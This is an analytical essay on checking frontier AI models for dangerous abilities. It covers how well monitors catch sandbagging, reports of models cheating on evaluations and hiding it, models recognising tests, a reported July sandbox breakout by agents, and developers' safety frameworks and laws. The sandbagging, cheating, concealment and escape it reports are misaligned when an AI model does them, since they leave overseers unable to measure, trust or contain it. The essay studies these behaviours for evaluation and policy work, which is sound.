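These rates are for single answers, and a model that sandbags on a whole test gives a monitor many chances to catch it. On the knowledge test, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, so the model got about 64 more of the 400 questions wrong. A monitor that caught 10% of those would raise about six correct alarms. But if it also raised false alarms on 2% of the other 336 questions, that would add about seven more. Evaluators would then struggle to tell that anything was wrong, so a detection rate is of little use without the false-alarm rate.

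Astra was following instructions in these tests. When OpenAI told it to underperform and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, but didn't tell it to evade the monitor, Astra didn't try to hide what it was doing. There is less evidence that models sandbag without being told to. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which some did, although Taylor and colleagues note that such behaviour has appeared in crafted scenarios. Even so, the tests behind an inability argument have to be reliable even for a model that is trying to fail them.

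### What a clean check is worth

Anthropic looked for unprompted sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card quoted by thezvi. It randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities, covering the final model, two earlier snapshots and a version trained only to be helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate mistakes or half-hearted effort, and a researcher reviewed the ones it flagged. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging, but warned that subtle sandbagging which the model didn't mention in its reasoning "could easily go undetected".

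Suppose that a share *q* of transcripts contain sandbagging and that the check catches a share *s* of those. The chance of finding none in *n* transcripts is

(1 − *qs*)^*n*

The 95% upper bound on *q* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/(*ns*). For 1,000 transcripts, the bound is 0.3% if the check is perfect and 0.6% if it catches half the cases. If the check catches only 2.1%, as OpenAI's working monitor did with Astra's coding, the bound is 14%. Only testing the check on planted cases can show which of these bounds is closest to the right one.

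The bound is also an average over all the tests in the sample, while a safety case may depend on one of them. If 10 of the 1,000 transcripts came from that test, its upper bound would be 26% even with a perfect check.

A developer may care more about the chance that the model is a sandbagger at all. Suppose that this chance is 5% before the check, and that the check flags 60% of sandbagging models and 5% of honest ones. If it flags nothing, the chance falls to

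(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 2.2%

A clean result cuts the risk that a model is sandbagging by a little more than half. The check would have to catch at least 82% of sandbagging models for a clean result to bring that risk below 1%, and about 98% to bring it below 0.1%. An alarm would raise the risk only to 39%, so most alarms would be false.

Combining checks helps if they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks of this quality all came back clean, the chance would fall to 0.4%. Three graders reading the same transcripts would lower it much less, because all of them would miss a case that leaves no trace in the text.

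thezvi suggests a check of a different kind, which is to compare each dangerous ability with related harmless ones. If a model is excellent at ordinary biology and oddly poor at the questions that bear on weapons, somebody should ask why. This could expose a model that sandbags narrowly, like Oak. It would be less help with one like Cedar, whose scores were low on many tests at once.

### The measurement that failed

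A low score can also be misleading when a model isn't trying to look weak. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

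| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR accepted none of these figures as a robust measurement. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, probably gives too low a figure, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives too high a figure if the model cheated because it was stuck. The true figure could be anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270. Excluding the attempts with cheating doesn't narrow the range, because it leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

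An argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability would need to use the high end of that range. If a developer had set the danger threshold at 40 hours, METR's usual rule would have put GPT-5.6 Sol safely below it, and either of the alternatives would have put it above. Some of the cheating is also evidence that the model can get around restrictions. When a model gets at files its evaluators meant to keep from it, a scoring rule that counts this as a failure understates that ability.

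METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend, which gave it no reason to expect a model far ahead of its rivals. That was a reasonable guess, but a trend can't rule out a sudden jump, and detecting such jumps is one of the main reasons to test a new model. METR also noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, although the company's review changed none of them.

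METR was somewhat reassured by how open the misbehaviour was. OpenAI had caught and reported incidents in which the model cheated or concealed what it had done, so it would probably have caught something worse as well. But METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### How often models cheat

Cheating is common, and GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1%. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that the rate depends heavily on how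 developers train their models.

NIST, the US standards agency, connects cheating to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and may find ways to earn them without doing the task. Evaluators now have to look for loopholes in their tests, much as developers look for them in model training.

AISI found that asking models about their cheating was unreliable. They didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their reasoning either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a benchmark in which models wrote an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes. A monitor that relied on these rationales would have missed more than a quarter of the episodes. AISI therefore regards its rates as lower bounds. NIST says the counts from its transcript-review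 tool are lower bounds too, even though people confirmed every case the tool reported.

By December 2026, the best models were cheating much less, at least in tests by the security start-up Gray Swan. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the results across 25 scenarios. The last column of the table applies each cheating rate to the 1,368 runs in METR's January 2026 suite (six runs on each of 228 tasks). This is only an illustration, since rates differ a lot between tests.

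| Model | Cheating rate | Runs affected out of 1,368 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 56 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 696 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 859 |

Reviewers could read 11 runs, or even 56, and judge each one individually. With 859 runs, the result would depend on the scoring rule, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a few cases can matter, though, if they occur on the longest tasks, which most affect a strong model's horizon. Gray Swan says the rate to aim for is very close to 0%, because agents encounter opportunities to cheat many times a day.

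The fall in detected cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra could reflect better behaviour, or it could be the development that METR warned about. The second possibility is hard to rule out because Astra has greater control over its written reasoning. But cheating usually takes actions, and OpenAI found that a monitor which saw only actions judged GPT-6 Astra more accurately than it judged GPT-5.6 Sol. Better behaviour is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the fall. Sandbagging is harder to detect from actions, because a deliberate failure can look exactly like an honest one.

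### Whether models recognise tests

A model that underperforms only on tests has to detect when it is being tested. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere, partly for this reason and partly because it had only three days for testing.

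Realistic tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's past coding tasks with simulated tools, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them. This compares with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which were real work. Since such awareness was so rare in real work, something about the simulation therefore prompted most of Astra's cases.

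These figures count only what models write down, and models can mention tests less often while getting better at recognising them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 had. It may have been worse at noticing, or have noticed without mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.6 also mentioned tests less than its predecessor, yet Anthropic's further analysis suggested that it could often distinguish tests from real use. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. thezvi observes that this reduced the model's written mentions of tests much more than its unspoken recognition of them.

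A model that recognises a test may try harder on it instead of sandbagging. But the more reliably a model recognises tests, the less evaluators can infer from its behaviour on them about how it behaves elsewhere.

### When to stop relying on a test

A tripwire for the tests themselves would be a result that obliges the developer to stop citing low scores, however low they are. Four such results seem reasonable:

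1. *The evaluators' checks miss too many planted sandbaggers.* The developer makes underperforming versions of the model in question and has people who don't know which they are look for them. On the assumptions above, the checks would have to catch at least 82% of them, with no more than 5% false alarms, to bring the risk below 1%.
2. *Training removes the margin of safety.* The developer trains the model on correct demonstrations of each dangerous task and uses the higher score. If that score comes too close to the danger level, the claim ends, whether or not the model had been sandbagging. It also ends if the task is one for which nobody can supply a demonstration or judge the result.
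3. *The verdict depends on how evaluators count cheating.* If one defensible scoring rule puts the model below the danger level and another puts it above, the test has not shown inability.
4. *The model does worse when it recognises a test.* Evaluators can compare its scores on runs where it mentions being tested with those where it doesn't, and its test scores with its success on similar real work. A gap larger than the margin of safety should end the claim.

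GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered the third of these in June 2026 for any danger level between about 11 and 270 hours. OpenAI's own results for Astra suggest that checks based on monitoring would fail the first, although training on demonstrations might still reveal Astra's abilities on tasks that people know how to solve. The percentages are debatable, and a developer who initially thought sandbagging less than 5% likely could accept a weaker check. It would have to give its reasons before seeing the scores, because afterwards it would be strongly tempted to choose the assumption that lets it maintain its claim.

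The skill that lets Astra sandbag undetected also weakens the monitoring a developer would fall back on. OpenAI has said it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to situations outside its training. In September it promised to share more about its approach in the coming months.

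## What developers' safety frameworks commit to

A limit of that kind can work as a tripwire only if the company says in advance where the limit is and what will happen when a model reaches it. Companies make these commitments in safety frameworks, which are public documents that list dangerous abilities and the precautions each one calls for. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR (2026) keeps a list of such policies, which also includes those of Amazon, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

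### Which indicators have a threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and one concerns AI that automates research. Task length, replication and the other indicators have no thresholds of their own, although the sabotage threshold mentions a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge".

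The table compares this policy with 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Companies revise these frameworks often, and Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some of the 2025 entries may therefore be out of date, most likely Meta's, which is the oldest.

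| Indicator | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Meta (February 2025) | xAI (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Replication tests | Absent | For study | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Unsupervised operation | Part of the sabotage threshold, without a number | For study | Absent | Absent | Absent |
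| Hidden communication | Absent by name | For study, as collusion with monitors | Exploratory, as stealth | Absent | Absent |
| Undetected underperformance | Only in advice to the industry | For study | Exploratory, as stealth | Absent | Absent |

No company in the table commits to act when any of the five indicators reaches a particular measured value. OpenAI comes closest to covering the indicators, but it lists them as "research categories", which it studies and may later move to the categories that require safeguards.

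Replication had a firmer place in earlier safety frameworks. In 2023, Anthropic committed to securing its weights if models became able to survive and replicate, which was one of the earliest tripwires. OpenAI's first framework, from the same year, tracked "model autonomy", and Google DeepMind's first, from 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves. By the versions in the table, OpenAI had moved replication to its study list and the other two had no separate threshold for it. Yet Claude models' success rate in Palisade's replication test rose from 6% to 81% between the releases of May 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be measurable, among other things, and realistic replication tests are hard to build. That difficulty doesn't make the ability less dangerous, and it is a reason to use an easier test as an early warning.

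Anthropic has also used task length to test models. In its 2024 review of how it had applied its policy, it described a benchmark of "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours", according to the log of changes in Anthropic (2026). METR later estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. A checkpoint at 2 to 8 hours would have given early warning, but Anthropic would have needed to add a higher one as models passed it.

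The frameworks do have thresholds for related dangers:

| Developer | Nearest threshold | How it is measured | Who decides | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sabotage; automated research | Tests, internal data and judgement | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Public reports on risk, and work towards published safety goals |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, at two levels | Tests and expert judgement | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security at the lower level; at the higher one, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
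| Google DeepMind | AI that greatly speeds up or automates AI research | Early-warning tests | Internal review councils | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Meta | None for loss of control, only for cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons | Whether the model would enable a listed attack | Senior leaders | No release at "high" risk; a stop to development at "critical" risk |
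| xAI | Dishonesty in under half of cases on one benchmark | That benchmark | The company | No deployment above the limit |

xAI's limit has the virtue of being a number, but it measures whether a model lies under pressure, which bears on trustworthiness. A perfectly honest model could still be able to replicate, and a model that fails the honesty test might be too weak to cause much harm.

### How a developer rules a capability out

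When a developer says that a model is below a threshold, it is making an inability argument. Anthropic's policy allows a fairly simple safety case, based largely on what models can't do, when sabotage first becomes plausible. As the risk gets harder to rule out, the case should also rely on monitoring, restricted access and evidence that models are not inclined to deceive.

Anthropic's specialists test the models, assess the risk and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues look for gaps in the argument. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

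Ruling out dangerous capabilities was difficult even when models were much weaker. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Low scores on those tests were poor evidence that a model lacked a capability. Anthropic's first policy also called for a safety buffer, so that testers would have warning while a model was still well below the danger level. In one area, Anthropic had no technique that could predict a buffer with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions instead of designing its tests to establish one.

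Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold is the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. By February 2026, the company no longer trusted its tests enough to rely on them alone to rule out that a model had crossed it. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy required the company to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised to report this for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published a report for Opus 4.6.

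This was a sensible response to an uncertain test. Anthropic did much of what the threshold would have required without waiting to settle whether the model had crossed it. But that only meant writing a report, and a company would find it harder to do the same if a threshold required it to stop selling a model.

That same month, Anthropic also argued in its first Risk Report that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic based this argument on internal tests, monitoring of how staff used the model and a staff survey. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate. On that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. METR also drew on its earlier review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6,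 for which it had seen five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR changed its mind partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research since its release. The absence of such reports is reasonable evidence for judging a model already in use, but no developer can have it before release. It is also a lagging indicator, because only the event Anthropic was trying to rule out could have contradicted it.

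### Testing the "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has a number in it, which makes it a good test of how a precise threshold works in practice. A model reaches it in either of two ways. It could be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has two conditions:

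1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the previous rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.
2. It is plausible that the automation of research is a substantial cause of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

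Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together multiply the effective resources behind a model by 9. At double the rate, those resources would have to grow by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a single year.

METR tested the claim with Anthropic's own data between mid-August and late October 2026. Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and agentic work, while progress in mathematics affects Epoch's version more. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was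 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to thezvi, who quotes the study.

METR attributed most of the speed-up in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in research, with a best guess of about 80%, 80,000 Hours reports. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the study and the policy that "the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed".

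The central estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of 2, but the interval extends well above 2. If we treat the interval as a rough guide to probability, there was about a 40% chance that the true rate had already doubled. A cautious company would claim to be under the threshold only if the top of the interval were below 2. With an interval of the same proportions, that would require a central estimate below about 1.36. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, so under this cautious rule it should already have stopped claiming to be below the threshold.

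The baseline adds more uncertainty. In a summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026) reposts in German, METR warns that Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. Anthropic's definition partly guards against this by requiring a comparison with the fastest earlier period as well as the expected rate. METR also gives reasons it might have underestimated the speed-up, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

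Anthropic's position changed within weeks. Its August Risk Report said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, so the statement was true but gave little hint of how close the figure was to two. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic was also about to go public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) reports that the company's 2 November filing warned that it might be approaching the threshold, and that the 10 November version said the threshold should be considered reached. METR's study was published between the two filings, on 5 November.

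Anthropic based the new position on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. The words "observe or expect" let the company act before the measured rate had clearly passed 2. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that much of its evidence on AI-driven acceleration comes from "lagging indicators", according to Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*.

### What the redactions hid

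METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say how much access it had and whether its findings depended on what was missing. It could also publish its overall conclusions freely, but it could not show outsiders why it believed them.

This has hurt the public debate, because outsiders were left with mostly the index scores to examine. Toby Ord estimated a 1.4-fold speed-up in response to those scores. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answers that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Both may be right, and readers can't tell how much difference the hidden evidence should make. METR says that even people who had seen the evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

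Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his two reasons for them: the details are commercially sensitive, and they could show rivals how to go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern when the details are research methods, but it is a weaker reason to withhold overall measurements, which might show that progress had sped up without showing anyone how.

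McCandlish is also the responsible scaling officer. He and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and both have a large interest in the company's success. As a partial check under the policy, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports. Roughly once a year, an outside party also reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

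### What crossing the threshold required

When 80,000 Hours wrote about the filing, Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications. Its policy does list what it will do once AI can automate research:

- fund unusual and ambitious projects to protect its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
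- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish its progress on all of this, with outside review.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts these among the things Anthropic commits to regardless of what its competitors do. But Anthropic commits only to pursuing the goals in a published roadmap, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. None of the goals requires Anthropic to slow down.

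Outside review is the firmest requirement. If a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions, Anthropic must give at least one independent reviewer a nearly complete copy. The reviewer may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and publishes an opinion on the argument and on whether the redactions were justified, though the redacted evidence stays private. The last Risk Report came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027.

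This threshold matters for withheld tools and access because, if models improve twice as fast, a developer has half as long between an early warning and the point at which a restriction stops working. The better records and security listed above would help. The list does not include more frequent testing, although a Risk Report every three to six months would then cover twice as much progress as before.

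### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

OpenAI's framework did not prevent its agents from breaking out in July. The company's response, which is more concrete than most of what the frameworks contain, includes training agents without live internet access, writing safety cases, and testing whether its strongest models can break containment. OpenAI has also said that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone.

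Training without live internet access strengthens premise 2 of the argument from withheld access, that the developer has withheld the affordance. Since the July agents got out through a shared package service, removing the live connection helps only if OpenAI also removes or isolates every service behind it. Some jobs can use a workable substitute, such as the stored copy of the internet that agents read in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project.

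The statement about sandboxing amounts to giving up the strict form of premise 3, that a model can't get around the restriction before someone notices. A safety case consistent with that statement has to assume that the sandbox may fail and show what would then catch the agents. Such a safety case is mainly a control argument, in which the sandbox is one of several barriers.

Containment tests measure premise 3 more directly than any benchmark does. METR's time horizon comes from tasks in which agents already have the tools they need, and Palisade's replication test gave the agent a target with a known flaw. In a containment test, the agent starts without a particular tool or type of access and succeeds by getting it. The test uses the developer's actual environment or a close copy, including mistakes that nobody has noticed. A breakout therefore shows directly that the agent can get out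 of that sandbox, while a benchmark score only supports a guess about whether it could.

The test can also cover the time limit in premise 3, which benchmarks leave out. If the people who normally respond to alerts don't know a test is under way, the developer can record how long they take to notice and stop the agent. In July, OpenAI's slowness to notice was more worrying than the agents' speed in getting out, and a test that recorded only the breakout would not measure that delay.

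A test in which no agent breaks out may still have missed a flaw. Suppose that only one agent in 700 would find a way out, but would share it with the rest, much as one agent found the Hugging Face logins in July. A test with 50 agents working separately would miss the flaw 93% of the time, and it would take about 2,100 agents to have a 95% chance of finding it. Tests should therefore include as many agents as normal use does, give them as long to work, and let them share what they find through any route the environment leaves open. The agents also have to try to break out. OpenAI found that it probably could not catch GPT-6 Astra secretly underperforming, so if such a model fails to break out, it may have failed on purpose.

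After a model breaks out of a sandbox, its developer should stop claiming that the sandbox contains it. Repairing the flaw it used should not be enough to restore that claim, because agents may find another flaw, as they did in July. A fair condition would be a new test of the repaired sandbox with the same model or a stronger one.

### Why the thresholds bind so loosely

Much of the wording in the frameworks is loose enough that two honest people could apply it to the same model and disagree. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on what is "plausible" and on a "moderate" capacity for subterfuge, and the company advises the industry to provide a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Anthropic says it uses such wording because AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It admits that one company's idea of a good risk assessment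 may be very different from another's, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge.

The acceleration threshold lends that reason some support, because people disagreed about the baseline, the index and the cause even though the threshold has a number. But the number also let METR and Cotra say publicly that Anthropic's position looked wrong, which they could not have done with vague wording. The company changed its position within days. A threshold can be useful despite imprecise measurement if it is clear enough for an outsider to challenge.

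Another weakness is that frameworks were developed around public release, when a company tests a finished model and decides whether to sell it. Most of the July attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, and models used inside a company often have more access than public ones. However, OpenAI's 2025 framework covered important agents used only internally, and Google DeepMind's required a safety case for large-scale internal use of models that could automate research.

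Anthropic's current policy goes further. Its Risk Reports must cover any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones did, and at least every model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it has such a model in use. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. METR identified three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that pace, 30 days is a large part of the time between one model and the next.

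Companies also tend to change thresholds as their models approach them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an early case. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define AI Safety Level 4, including the warning-sign tests for it, before any model reached Level 3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections without having published those tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its policy did define the abilities that would require Level 4.

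The acceleration threshold changed too. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of progress. Anthropic called this a clarification that didn't significantly alter the policy, but the choice made a large difference because doubling productivity need not double progress. By autumn, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but even if staff overstated the earlier gain threefold, the true gain would have met the productivity version of the threshold months before November.

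Anthropic's choice is defensible, since what matters for safety is how fast models improve, and self-reported productivity is a bad measure of that. But it would have been better to keep the productivity version as an earlier warning with lighter requirements. Anthropic says in its policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

The most consequential revision came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back models unilaterally. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards, or interim measures, were in place. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and only the recommendations are meant to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. In *Anthropic Responsible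 Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and objects that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If the more careful developers stop, they lose the ability to do safety research on the best models, and the least careful set the pace. Anthropic says this had not happened at the time of writing but seemed likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI made a similar allowance in 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

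The argument is strong when a rival is close behind and less careful. It is much weaker when a company is deciding whether to fix its own sandbox before the next large run, because a delay of days or weeks sets the company back little and the benefit of the fix doesn't depend on what others do. Anthropic could have narrowed its promise to pause to cases like that instead of dropping it. It did keep one narrower promise. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, Anthropic will delay its own until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. A company with close competitors will rarely have that evidence, and the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

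Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should, and says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its policy doesn't cover. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading developers to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. If they mean it, the reason for dropping the unilateral promise is weaker, because each company could make its own pause conditional on the others'. Each would then need to know what the others' internal models can do, and at present they mostly have to rely on what the others tell them.

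## What public institutes, outside evaluators and laws track

Governments and other developers need to know what a company's internal models can do. So does anyone asked to accept that a model is safe because it lacks some tool or access. Some of this information comes from public institutes, outside evaluators and laws, and a developer has less control over it than over its own reports.

### Government institutes

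The UK AI Security Institute has a broad public testing programme. Between November 2023 and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI studied more than 30 leading systems, some of them open-weight. It usually runs each task ten times per model. Its published work touches on all five indicators, though unevenly:

| Indicator | What AISI has measured |
|---|---|
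| Task length | The length of hacking tasks models complete alone, and success on software tasks that take an expert over an hour (under 5% in late 2023, over 40% by mid-2025) |
| Replication tests | Separate steps of replication, in a sandbox |
| Unsupervised operation | Whether models finish long tasks without help, but not how long agents go before someone has to correct them |
| Hidden communication | How well models control their written reasoning, but not whether isolated agents can make contact |
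| Undetected underperformance | Whether models can sandbag when told to, and how often they cheat |

The trends report gives mostly combined results. AISI chose not to compare developers in it and keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret. That is sensible for a security body, but readers can't tell from combined results whether a particular company's model has passed a given level. AISI has published figures for particular models elsewhere, including GPT-6 Astra. It also warns that it may underestimate the most a model can do, and inability arguments depend on that maximum.

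The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST, whose work on cheating is relevant to underperformance that goes undetected. The government may now see much more than it publishes. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to the top models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so outsiders can't tell which abilities the government tests or whether any result would lead it to ask for a delay. A secret threshold could still restrain a company, but outsiders couldn't check that the government had applied it.

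The EU AI Office works largely from documents that developers must send it, and METR gives it technical assistance. On 2 August 2026, the office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on the most advanced models.

Neither AISI nor the EU's rules set a threshold for any of the five indicators at which a developer must act. The EU leaves developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

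### What the laws require

METR (2026) compares the main laws as they stood in late July. The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, with some exceptions. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set the threshold at 10²⁶ and apply most of their duties only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. All four laws cover loss of control, but their thresholds measure the size of a training run or a company. A developer can cross them before anyone has tested what its model can do.

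| Law | Start | Models used only inside the company | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Definition leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators for new leading models, and at least every six months for the most capable |
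| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Risk summaries to the state every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Developer must disclose how far outsiders were involved |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California | As in New York | Yearly audit of whether the developer followed its procedures |

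The American laws make a developer's own safety framework binding. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million revenue threshold. The state can enforce only what the framework contains, and none of the five developers compared earlier has set a score on any of the five indicators that triggers a required response, so the state has nothing precise to enforce on those indicators. The law may even discourage precision, because a company that promised a particular response at a particular score is easier to fine than one that promised to use its judgement.

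The law firm Skadden notes in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) that SB 53 doesn't create new liability for harm caused by AI. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, sees an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. It is much harder to agree on what a framework should contain than on whether to publish one.

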